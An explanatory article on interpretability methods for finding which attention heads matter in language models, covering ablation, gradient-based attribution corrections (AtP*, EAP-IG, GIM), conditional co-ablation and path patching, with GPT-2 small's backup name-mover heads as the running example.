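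Whether a component is necessary or sufficient depends on the state of the other components. Head A of the OR gate is necessary only when B is gone. The pair is necessary in either case, but only ablating both heads together can show this. Likewise, denoising shows that a component is sufficient in one particular damaged run, where other parts it relies on may still be working.

Interpretability claims often go further than this evidence allows. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the step from "patching these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism". Other components may be able to produce the same behaviour, so the patching result doesn't establish that the chosen ones are unique or necessary. Necessity also depends on the input. A head could be indispensable for one sentence in ten and replaceable in the rest,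 and its average ablation score would be small. The paper recommends testing in both directions, though this wouldn't find a backup that writes nothing in the clean run.

Whether A is important therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. A's ablation score of zero is correct if the question is whether removing A alone would make the model fail. Denoising is the better test of which components can produce the output, and A is one of them. To find out what must be removed to stop the behaviour, the researcher has to remove A and B together.

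None of these tests shows which component produced the answer in an ordinary run, though a direct-effect measurement comes closer. By that measure, the name movers in GPT-2 small contribute far more than the backups, although removing only the name movers does almost the same damage as removing only the backups.

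## How far do corrected gradient scores go?

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each component on its own. Its score for an important component can be too low because the estimate falls short of the real patching effect, or because the real effect is small when other parts of the model compensate. AtP*, by Kramár and colleagues, mainly corrects estimation errors. A later method tries to recover the importance that compensation hides, so it deliberately departs from the single-patch effect.

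### Why a gradient can come out near zero

At each position, an attention head computes a vector called a *query* and compares it with a *key* from each position it could attend to, which gives each of those positions a score. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the positions' *value* vectors.

The softmax is flat where one position gets nearly all the attention. If only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x measures how far that score exceeds the rest. Suppose x is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, which gives weights of 0.998 and 0.5. Patching then lowers the weight by 0.498. But the slope at x = 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.015, about 3% of the actual change.

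Cancellation can also produce a near-zero score. Suppose that patching a component directly removes 3 from the margin, but later components then oppose the answer less and add back 2.7, so the true drop is 0.3. If the gradient overestimates the later response by 10%, at 2.97, the predicted drop is 0.03, a tenth of the true drop. Copy suppression creates this kind of cancellation for the name movers, because the negative heads lower the logit of whatever name the name movers raise.

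### Recomputing the attention weights

For queries and keys, AtP* calculates the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. To score a query, the method takes the query from the corrupted run, combines it with the keys from the clean run and works out the new attention weights. The estimate is then

estimated effect of a query = Σ (wₖ′ − wₖ) · ∂L/∂wₖ

where wₖ is the clean weight on position k, wₖ′ is the recomputed one, L is the measure of performance and the sum runs over all positions. In the example, the change in weight is now the correct 0.498.

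A key takes more work because it can affect the attention of every later position, so the sum also has to run over those positions. Recomputing every softmax separately for every key would take computation that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by using the fact that changing one score doesn't change the proportions among the other weights. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

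The correction applies only to the queries and keys. A neuron in an earlier layer that influences the same attention weights still gets its score from an ordinary gradient, which passes back through the flat part of the softmax.

### Blocking one layer at a time

To deal with cancellation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the gradient once for each layer and each time block whatever flows back through that layer. They call this *GradDrop*. Blocking a layer amounts to holding its output at the clean value, so a component's effect through that layer disappears from the estimate. With N layers, the score is

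GradDrop score = average over prompt pairs of [1/(N − 1)] · Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

The divisor is N − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the model in the cancellation example has 12 layers and the whole later response comes from one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 3, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.03. The score is (3 + 0.3)/11, or 0.3. This matches the true drop only by coincidence, since the same numbers give 0.11 in a 36-layer model. But both scores are well above the uncorrected estimate of 0.03, and their purpose is to get the component onto the list of candidates for real patching.

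GradDrop needs N extra backward passes, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. It rarely makes a good score much worse, because most components act through only a few later layers and blocking the others changes nothing.

Blocked estimates for the same component can have opposite signs. Suppose a component adds 3 to the margin directly but makes a later layer subtract 3.3. It hurts the answer overall, yet blocking the later layer makes it look helpful. AtP* drops the signs before averaging so that the estimates don't cancel, which means the final score shows that the component matters but not whether it helps or hurts. A researcher who then patches the top candidates recovers the sign by measuring their actual effects, but someone who builds a circuit straight from AtP* scores can't tell a name mover from a negative name mover.

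### What AtP* finds and what it can't

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored single neurons in one set of tests, and each head's queries, keys, values and outputs in another, treating every token position separately. In one pair of prompts, one prompt asked for Barcelona's country and the other for Beijing's. They compared methods by how many model runs each needed to find and confirm the components with the largest patching effects.

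Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives that don't use gradients, such as patching random groups of components. For attention in Pythia-12B on the city prompts, the worst misses were mostly queries and keys, and recomputing the softmax corrected many of these misses.

GradDrop helped with a few neurons. For the three largest misses that it corrected, the ratios of direct effect to total effect were 12.2, 5.35 and 0. A ratio of 12.2 means that later components offset about 92% of the neuron's direct effect. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

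Cancellation depends heavily on the prompts, so averaging over many of them reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For larger sets of pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

AtP* did noticeably worse on the name task when compared with denoising instead of noising, and the AtP* paper has no satisfactory explanation for this. This weakness matters for finding backups, because denoising, which restores a component, is the direction of patching that reveals both heads of an OR gate.

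The AtP* paper also provides a check for components that AtP* has missed. It patches random subsets of components, compares the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't, and puts an upper limit on that component's effect. But like AtP*, the check is meant to measure the effect of patching one component alone. Each subset includes any given component with a probability of 1% or 3%. Suppose two heads form an OR gate, so that patching either one alone has an effect of 0 and patching both has an effect of 1. The check's expected estimate for each head would be only 0.01 or 0.03, because the other head is rarely in the same subset. Each head would be judged unimportant, which is correct if importance is defined as the effect of patching one component alone.

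Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that compensation can hide components from this measure, and they suggest that GradDrop partly corrects for this. In the example, if the later layer restored the full 3, the patching effect would be zero but the GradDrop score would still be 3/11, or 0.27. GradDrop works here because the later layer already responds to small changes in the intact model. It can't correct for a backup that switches on only after a large change, because the gradient doesn't include that backup's response.

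### Averaging gradients between two prompts

The flat part of a curve is a problem only if the gradient comes from there. Hanna and colleagues therefore take gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt, a method they call edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They blend the two prompts' input embeddings, run the model on each blend and average the results. For the edge from component u to component v, the score is

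score = (zᵤ′ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σ ∂L/∂zᵥ, taken at the blends k/m for k = 1, …, m

Here zᵤ and zᵤ′ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, zᵥ is the input of v, L is a loss, and k/m is the share of the clean prompt in the blend. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the method needs about five times as many gradient computations as the plain version.

Averaging gradients can give credit to components that the intact model's gradient misses. In the toy OR gate, both heads have a gradient score of 0 because the function is flat while both are working. If blending the prompts raises both heads' outputs evenly from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 until their sum reaches 1 and 0 after that. Each head's score is the average slope, ½, or 0.4 if the average uses five points. An AND gate also gives each head ½, so EAP-IG, like a Shapley value, shows that the heads matter but not how they combine.

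The method also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the loss, because the gradient of the divergence isn't zero on a blended prompt. On the clean prompt, the divergence between the model and itself is zero, which is its minimum, so the ordinary gradient is zero for every edge.

In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG improved most on plain attribution patching where the plain method had missed something indispensable. On a subject-verb agreement task, the circuits found by plain attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. The smaller circuits lacked the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG scored highly. On a task that requires naming the country of a capital city, the faithfulness of EAP-IG circuits was at least 0.2 higher at every size.

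EAP-IG's advantage over plain EAP in estimating patching effects was mostly at the very top of the ranking, among the first 50 edges or so. Its scores correlated better with the real effects (above 0.8 on every task), but its ranking of all the edges matched the real ranking less well than plain EAP's did, and its total error wasn't consistently lower.

Averaging the gradients brought little benefit on the Mary and John task. Measured by logit difference, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8. Averaging also doesn't undo cancellation that holds all the way from one prompt to the other. If a later component always cancels nine tenths of what an earlier one adds, all five gradients include that same cancellation.

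### When two positions carry the same value

Compensation can also happen inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* calls this *attention self-repair*. It occurs when a head attends strongly to several positions that carry similar information. Lowering the score of one position shifts its weight to the others, so the head's output hardly changes.

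Suppose a head attends to three positions with values of 1, 1 and 0 and attention scores of 4, 4 and 0. An ablation lowers one of the scores of 4 to 0.

| Scores | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 0, 4, 0 | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 |

Lowering one score costs 0.009 and lowering both costs 0.324, about 19 times the sum of the separate losses.

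The gradient is small for the same reason. Let sⱼ be the weight on position j, aⱼ its score, and gⱼ the rate at which the output z rises with that weight. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other positions k

If the positions with large weights all have the same g, their terms are zero, leaving only the terms for positions with tiny weights. In the example, the gradient is 0.495 × 0.009, or about 0.0045, even though one more unit of weight on the same position would add 1.

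In this case, the result from AtP* depends on whether the researcher patches a key or a query. Patching one key changes one score, and the recomputed weights correctly give a loss of 0.009, so the key still looks unimportant. Patching a query can change all three scores. If the corrupted query lowers both high scores to 0, the recomputed weights give the full loss of 0.324. Recomputing the softmax therefore reveals shared attention only when the patch disturbs both positions.

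### Changing the backward pass

The same researchers propose *Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM), which alters the gradient computation in three places and leaves the model's ordinary run unchanged.

GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before computing the softmax gradient. This flattens the attention weights, so positions with different values get enough weight to keep the gradient from vanishing. In the three-position example, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the formula now gives 0.030 for each of the two positions. Multiplying by the fall of 4 in each score and adding the results gives a joint estimate of 0.24, compared with 0.036 from the ordinary gradient and a true joint loss of 0.32. (If the calculation also divides the gradient by the temperature, the estimate is 0.12.) The researchers chose this technique because it approximated joint ablation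 well in experiments, and they don't derive it from the joint effect.

GIM also holds the normalisation factor constant, so that rescaling can't hide part of a component's contribution. Kramár and colleagues had considered the same change and concluded that it would generally not help for small components. But they were estimating the effect of a single patch, which includes rescaling, so their estimate should include it too. GIM is meant to measure the contribution before rescaling.

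GIM's remaining change is to halve the gradient where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. If X is 3, the query is 4X = 12 and the key is 5X = 15, their product is 180. Setting X to zero removes 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360, because it counts the 180 once through the query and again through the key.

The researchers admit that GIM's halving is too coarse for a component that acts on only one of the two factors in a product. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, for example, steer the name movers by changing their queries. A route through a later head's query passes through two products, query times key and attention weight times value, so GIM would count it at a quarter of its ordinary strength, before any effect of the temperature. The same reduction applies to the part of the negative heads' response to the name movers that runs through the negative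 heads' queries. GIM may therefore reduce cancellation from copy suppression, but it also gives less weight to useful routes.

### What GIM gains

The researchers tested whether attention self-repair is common by looking among the most influential attention weights for cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. They found such cases in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together did more damage than ablating each separately did in total. The researchers selected cases with nearly equal g, which is the formula's condition for self-repair, so the result confirms the mechanism more than it shows how much self-repair distorts a typical score.

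On the MIB benchmark, Bayat Makou and colleagues still described EAP-IG in 2026 as the method with the best average, citing the benchmark's 2025 results. GIM's researchers report a higher average for their own method on the performance score, and a tie on the score for closeness to the model:

| Method | Average CPR (higher is better) | Average CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
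| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had a higher CPR than EAP-IG in all 11 combinations of model and task. But on the Mary and John task with GPT-2 small, patching each edge separately did better than GIM, with a CPR of 2.30 compared to 2.24.

The researchers suggest that GIM leads only on CPR because it is better at telling positive from negative contributions, a distinction lost in CMD, which uses absolute scores. If so, GIM is useful for identifying the negative components, but its high CPR does not measure how well its circuits reproduce the model.

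It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting attention self-repair. The researchers tested GIM's parts by using it to score input words, which takes less computation than finding circuits. They measured how far the model's output fell, as a share of the original, when they replaced the highest-scoring words. These are the results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles:

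| Version of GIM | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Without constant normalisation | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Without halving at products | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Without the softmax temperature | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The temperature made the least difference here, and in some other settings leaving it out improved the result. It mattered more for one Qwen model on a hate-speech dataset, where the score fell from 0.63 to 0.50 without it. Most of the improvement on BoolQ came from the changes unrelated to shared attention.

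### When gradients rank redundant components high

The corrections so far raise scores that are too low. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports the opposite problem, where components have large gradients but small ablation effects. Ye trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists than those in training. Each model had 16 attention heads and 4 MLP layers.

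The gradient score here isn't attribution patching. It measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in a component's weights:

gradient score = average size of the gradient with respect to the component's weights / √(number of weights)

Ye compared the ranking by this score with the ranking by mean ablation, which was based on the drop in the share of lists the model got entirely right. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. Among the ten sorting models, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

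In the sorting models, heads that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation ("gradient bloats") were mostly in the second layer, and heads with the opposite pattern ("hidden heroes") were mostly in the last. Ablating a single bloat lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but ablating all of a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8. In one model, ablating bloats one at a time slightly raised accuracy on average, but ablating them all together lowered it from 73% to zero.

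Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure comes from dividing by the average drop from removing one component instead of the sum of the drops. The paper's counts imply three or four such heads per model. If the joint test removed only these heads, their separate drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint damage would be closer to four times that sum.

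Even this excess doesn't prove that the heads compensate for one another. Suppose three heads each contribute 1 to a total margin of 2.5, and none reacts to the others. Removing any one leaves a margin of 1.5 and the right answer, while removing all three makes the margin −0.5 and the answer wrong. Accuracy drops only after the joint removal, even though the effects on the margin add up.

Ye says that gradients overvalue the bloats, but the sorting models depended on them as a group. Removing the two most extreme bloats from those models did more damage on average (25.4 points) than removing the two most extreme heroes (13.9 points), though the damage from removing the bloats varied a lot between models. So for sorting, the gradient ranking was arguably the better guide and single ablation was misleading. For reversing, the heroes did matter more (36.4 points, against 10.1 for the bloats).

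The gradients may also have been large in early layers for reasons unrelated to redundancy. In the sorting models, the average gradient was more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last. Ye's result is a reason to be cautious about using weight gradients to decide what to prune. It applies less directly to attribution patching, which multiplies a gradient by the actual change in a component's output. Ye leaves pretrained language models to future work.

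### Can one score find both negative components and backups?

Negative components are the easier of the two to detect with gradients. A head that lowers the logit of "Mary" has a clear effect in the intact model, so any of these methods can give it a large score. It is harder to keep the sign of that score and use it correctly.

A backup is harder. In Gong and colleagues' construction, the gradient for the dormant backup b is (1 − q)·w, where w is the signal that the primary path supplies. It is zero in the intact model, where the path is at full strength (q = 1). This is how each correction treats such a case:

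| Correction | Main error it reduces | Sign of the score | Score of the dormant backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed attention weights | Flat softmax at a query or key | Lost in AtP* | 0 |
| GradDrop | Cancelling routes | Lost | 0 |
| EAP-IG | Flat regions between the two prompts | Kept if wanted | About half of w |
| GIM | Shared attention, rescaling and double counting | Kept if wanted | 0 |

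Recomputing a softmax doesn't help because the backup and the primary path don't compete inside a softmax. Blocking a layer or halving a gradient leaves a zero gradient at zero. EAP-IG gives a different result because its blended prompts also weaken the primary path. If q and b's output both rise evenly from 0 to 1 between the prompts, the average of 1 − q is ½.

EAP-IG with signed scores therefore comes closest to handling both kinds of component, but it has important gaps. Its formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's outputs on the two prompts, so a backup that writes nothing on either prompt scores zero whatever the gradient is. The blends of the two prompts also weaken the name movers and the backups together, and never produce a state in which the name movers are gone and the backups still have a name to copy. Head 11.2 in GPT-2 small hurts the answer when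 the name movers are present and helps when they are missing, so an average over both kinds of state could be near zero.

There is also no direct evidence that EAP-IG finds both groups in practice, because Hanna and colleagues had no good test of completeness. Their gradient-based circuits fell furthest short of those from real patching on the Mary and John task, where both groups are known.

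## What does removing components together reveal?

Gong and colleagues test GPT-2 small with only its name movers removed, which none of the gradient methods discussed so far do. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much each remaining head matters in the damaged model and compares this with how much the same head mattered before the removal.

### Measuring each head twice

The researcher first chooses a set S of components that carry the behaviour, such as the three name movers. For every other component u, the method compares two effects on the model's logits, z:

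effect with S present = z(intact) − z(u removed)

effect with S removed = z(S removed) − z(S and u removed)

score of u = size of the second effect − size of the first

A high score means that u matters more once S is gone. Each effect is a list of logit changes, one for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. To turn the list into one number, Gong and colleagues take the variance of the changes and weight each token by its probability p in the intact model:

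size = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit and v̄ is the weighted average change. Raising every logit by the same amount has a size of zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

If "Mary" and "John" are the only tokens and the intact model gives each a probability of ½, the size is a quarter of the squared change in the margin.

| Head | Drop in margin, S present | Drop in margin, S removed | Score |
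|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.25 − 0.01 = +0.24 |
| Steady helper | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative head | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.04 − 0.36 = −0.32 |
| Head that changes sides | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0.09 − 0.09 = 0 |

Ranking components by their effect in the damaged model alone would put the steady helper first, because it matters a lot in both the intact and damaged models. Subtracting each component's effect in the intact model puts the backup first instead.

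The last two rows show a limitation. Squaring discards the direction of an effect, so a head that stops opposing the answer gets a low score, even though its change supports the margin. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating head 10.7 raises the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 once the name movers are gone. Judged by the margin alone, the head's effect gets smaller in size, so a method that ranks heads by growth would place it low. Conditional co-ablation therefore searches for heads that take over, and it can miss the reduction in suppression that supplies much of the compensation in GPT-2 small.

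The method needs no gradients, only two runs per candidate head, one run with S removed, and one of the intact model. With 141 candidates, that is 283 runs besides the intact one. Using 48 prompts on a single GPU, Gong and colleagues ran it in about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Pairing every candidate with each name mover separately would take 567 runs and miss interactions among three or more heads.

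### Finding the known backups

Wang and colleagues listed eight backups. Gong and colleagues tested whether the method ranks these eight above the other 133 candidates. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The columns below show the ROC-AUC when heads are ranked by their scores from the intact model, by their scores from the model without its name movers, and by the difference between the two scores.

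| Score | Intact | Name movers removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* (GradDrop) | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Conditional co-ablation is the top right entry. Most of its advantage comes from comparing the two states, since AtP* does almost as well when used the same way. Even plain attribution patching reaches 0.911, with only one forward and one backward pass in each state.

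Despite an AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight documented backup heads ranked in the top eight, and about six ranked in the top twenty. Dividing the second effect by the first, instead of subtracting, raised the AUC to 0.984 and put all eight in the top twenty. Gong and colleagues kept the subtraction partly because division becomes unstable when the first effect is close to zero.

Two measures that need no ablation also do well. *Co-activation* measures how closely the size of a head's output rises and falls with the name movers' outputs across prompts, and it scores 0.93. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" scores 0.96, but it requires already knowing what name movers do.

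Ranking heads by how much their direct effect on the margin grows after the removal scores 0.971, better than conditional co-ablation. This measure was made for the task, and it has a built-in advantage because Wang and colleagues used almost the same measurement to pick the eight backups. Its top eight repeatedly included head 10.7, which Gong and colleagues treat as a fault because it isn't a backup. But including 10.7 is correct for a researcher who wants to find everything that keeps the margin up.

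Conditional co-ablation may also benefit from the way the list was made, since both involve removing the name movers. To check this, Gong and colleagues built a second list from the intact model only. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little to the margin. This gave five heads: three of the documented backups, plus 11.1 and 11.6. On this list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983, co-activation 0.955 and single ablation 0.444. (Head 11.6 had also responded reliably when Ahmad and colleagues varied the name movers' signal.)

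In the resample ablations by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, three of the eight heads on the original list barely responded to the removal of the name movers, and the effects of heads 10.6 and 11.9 grew by only 0.10 and 0.07. A method that recovers the full list therefore recovers some heads that barely act as backups under resample ablation.

### Removing the wrong heads

The backup heads rank high only when the heads they back up are missing. To test whether any serious damage would make the same late heads more important, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that most resembled the name movers in the drop in the margin, the size of the overall change in the output, and the average layer. With these groups as S, the AUC averaged about 0.40 on two new sets of prompts, compared with 0.944 and 0.934 for the real name movers.

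The method also does more than rank late heads highly. All eight backups are in the last three layers, and when Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in those layers, the AUC was still 0.909.

But this dependence on S is also the method's main practical weakness, because the researcher has to supply S. Leaving name movers out of S does no harm here, since one gives an AUC of 0.94 and two give 0.97. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74. Using the S-inhibition heads as S instead, which belong to the same circuit but do a different job, gives 0.69. In a circuit that nobody has mapped, a researcher would have no list of backups to reveal a bad choice of S. Gong and colleagues leave the choice of S as a separate problem.

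### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

A head can matter more after the removal without being what maintains the margin. Gong and colleagues therefore took the top eight heads from each of several rankings and ran three tests on each group.

| How the eight heads were chosen | Documented backups | Extra loss when frozen | Incompleteness | Distance from backup removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
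| Published list | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Ablation effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| AtP* in the intact model | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The freezing test again held the chosen heads at their intact outputs while the name movers were missing. Freezing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation lowered the margin by a further 0.90. Freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread, so the selected heads' response does support the margin. But freezing the eight heads chosen by AtP*, none of them a documented backup, lowered it even more. A large drop shows that a group's response matters, but not that the group consists of backups. For instance, a frozen negative head would keep lowering the logit of "Mary" at full strength,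 which would also reduce the margin.

The incompleteness test adapts Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. It compares how much the margin falls when the name movers are removed from the full model and from a circuit:

incompleteness = |drop in the full model − drop in the circuit|

If the full model loses 0.3 and the circuit loses 0.77, the incompleteness is 0.47. Gong and colleagues started from a circuit with that incompleteness, and adding the eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it to 0.24. The published circuit, which includes all the documented backups, had an incompleteness of 0.30.

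Adding the heads with the largest ablation effects after the removal narrowed the gap further, to 0.18, even though only one was a documented backup and freezing the group had almost no effect. Incompleteness is a comparison of only two numbers, so adding heads can bring them closer for reasons unrelated to backup behaviour. The fall from 0.47 to 0.24 is therefore also weak evidence by itself.

For the third test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with each group of eight heads, and compared the margin on each prompt with the margin after removing the name movers and the documented backups. The heads from conditional co-ablation came closest, with an average difference of 0.99, compared with 1.24 for random heads. It is hard to call this a close match, as Gong and colleagues do, because removing the name movers and documented backups lowers the margin by only 1.30 in total.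 The match is better across the whole output distribution, where the KL divergence was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

Another experiment bears on whether backups switch on or respond gradually. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps instead of removing them, and measured the average drop from ablating a single backup:

| Name movers' output reduced by | Drop from ablating one backup |
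|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The steps are almost equal, which fits a response with a fixed slope better than a switch at a particular strength. But averaging could hide individual switches, as it could in Ahmad and colleagues' test.

### Results outside the name task

The evidence is weaker where no list of backups exists. Gong and colleagues tested four starting sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads) with three prompt formats each, giving twelve cases. In each case, they removed the starting set and then froze the candidate heads one at a time. The additional loss from freezing a head measured how much that head had been repairing. They then compared the ranking by repair with the ranking by conditional co-ablation, using different prompts for the two rankings.

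The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only +0.123, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.201. It was highest for the name movers (0.204) and close to zero for the duplicate token heads (0.030). So the score contains some information about repair, but a researcher couldn't rely on it to order the heads. Some disagreement is expected, because many heads may repair so little that their order is mostly noise. The rankings also differ on negative heads, because freezing reveals the benefit of weaker suppression and the growth score tends to miss it.

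They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, including Pythia, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten other heads, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. In all eight models, removing ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random heads, 6.7 times as much on average. Without one Qwen model, where it did 22 times as much, the average falls to about 3.6.

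AtP* scores, computed on the intact model without removing the first set of heads, did slightly better on average, at 6.9, so conditional co-ablation had no overall advantage here.

### Freezing parts of the model

Freezing can also separate the different reasons for a small ablation score. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head and froze the outputs of all later components, once with the normalisation factor frozen as well and once with it free to change. The difference between the two results is the part due to rescaling. Each choice of what to hold fixed gives the drop a different meaning:

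| Procedure | Held at intact values | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ablation | Nothing | Effect after all compensation and breakage |
| Normalisation frozen | Normalisation factors | The same, without rescaling |
| Later components frozen | Outputs of later heads and MLP layers | Direct effect, with rescaling |
| Both frozen | Everything after the head | Direct effect alone |

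Suppose the drop is 1.0 when normalisation and the later components are both frozen, 0.8 when only normalisation can change, and 0.3 when nothing is frozen. Normalisation has then made up for 0.2 of the drop, and the later components for another 0.5. These shares depend on which one the researcher unfreezes first, because rescaling also changes the effect of whatever the later components add.

When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation factors during conditional co-ablation, the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983, and the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling had made unrelated heads look more important after the removal, so freezing the factors made the backups stand out more.

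Freezing everything downstream is a poor way to find the early parts of a circuit, because it blocks useful effects on later components as well as compensation by them. For example, if the name movers are frozen, removing an S-inhibition head changes almost nothing, so the head looks irrelevant.

### Following one route at a time

Path patching changes only chosen routes through the model. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it from routes between attention heads to any set of routes. They start by writing out the model so that each route has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the stream, this gives

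output = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

In a normal run, all four copies of x are the same. A researcher can replace one copy with another input, for example x₃, to change only the route that passes through both layers.

This distinguishes two arrangements that Heimersheim and Nanda say look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A's output and strengthens or cancels it.

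Copy suppression is an example of the second arrangement. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the margin and a negative head responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 2.

| Route replaced | Remaining total | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover directly to output | −1 | 3 |
| Name mover to negative head | 3 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 |

Ordinary ablation gives only the last row. Path patching shows that the drop of 2 is a contribution of 3 minus a suppression of 1.

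Path patching measures what each route carries in the intact model, so it doesn't show what would happen if the name mover were missing. When the researcher replaces only the direct route, a backup head still receives the name mover's real output and doesn't take over. Conditional co-ablation measures how the model's reliance on other heads changes after a head is removed.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also use path patching to test whether a proposed set of routes explains a behaviour. They give the real input to the proposed routes and an unrelated input to the others, and compute

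share explained = 1 − (average change in loss) / (average change if no route counts as important)

They take the absolute size of the change on each example first, so that improvements on some examples can't hide damage on others.

They tried this on induction heads in a small model with two attention layers. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, and an induction head uses these marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. The routes in this account explained only 28% of what the induction heads do. Adding routes through other first-layer heads, mainly where those heads attend from a token to itself, raised the share to 49%. Ablating the heads in the standard account would have shown that they matter, but not that the account leaves out so many routes.

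### What this means for pruning

Pruning deletes parts of a model to make it smaller or faster, usually starting with those that have the lowest importance scores. This is risky when parts compensate for each other, as the name movers and backups do in GPT-2 small, because each part's score can be low only while the others are present. The scores also go out of date during pruning, since deleting a name mover makes some of the remaining heads more important.

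It is safer to test a proposed group by deleting all of it at once. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithfulness to Refusal* for *neuron rows*, the sets of weights that each produce one number in a layer's output. They ranked all the rows with several methods, set the lowest-ranked 30% to zero, and measured the model's perplexity on ordinary text. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to guessing among 100 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

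| Ranking method | Perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B after removing 30% of rows |
|---|---|
| Average activation | 139,874 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 |
| Combined ranking of the last two | 66 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation is an attribution method that passes credit for the output back through the model one layer at a time. Both attribution methods were far better than average activation at finding rows that could safely be removed together. Removing only the rows that both methods ranked in the lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 10.7, though this removes fewer rows than using either method alone.

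A ranking can be highly repeatable and still be useless for choosing what to delete, as the ranking by average activation was. It hardly changed when Eswar and colleagues computed it from 8 text samples instead of 128, with a rank correlation of 0.994. The ranking by layer-wise relevance propagation was less repeatable, with a correlation of 0.913.

### Claims that a capability is gone

Removing the parts that seem to produce a behaviour doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour. Gong and colleagues warn that a model can reroute the computation, leading a researcher to conclude wrongly that an edit has removed it. After they deleted all eleven name movers and backups from GPT-2 small, the model was still 71% accurate on the name task.

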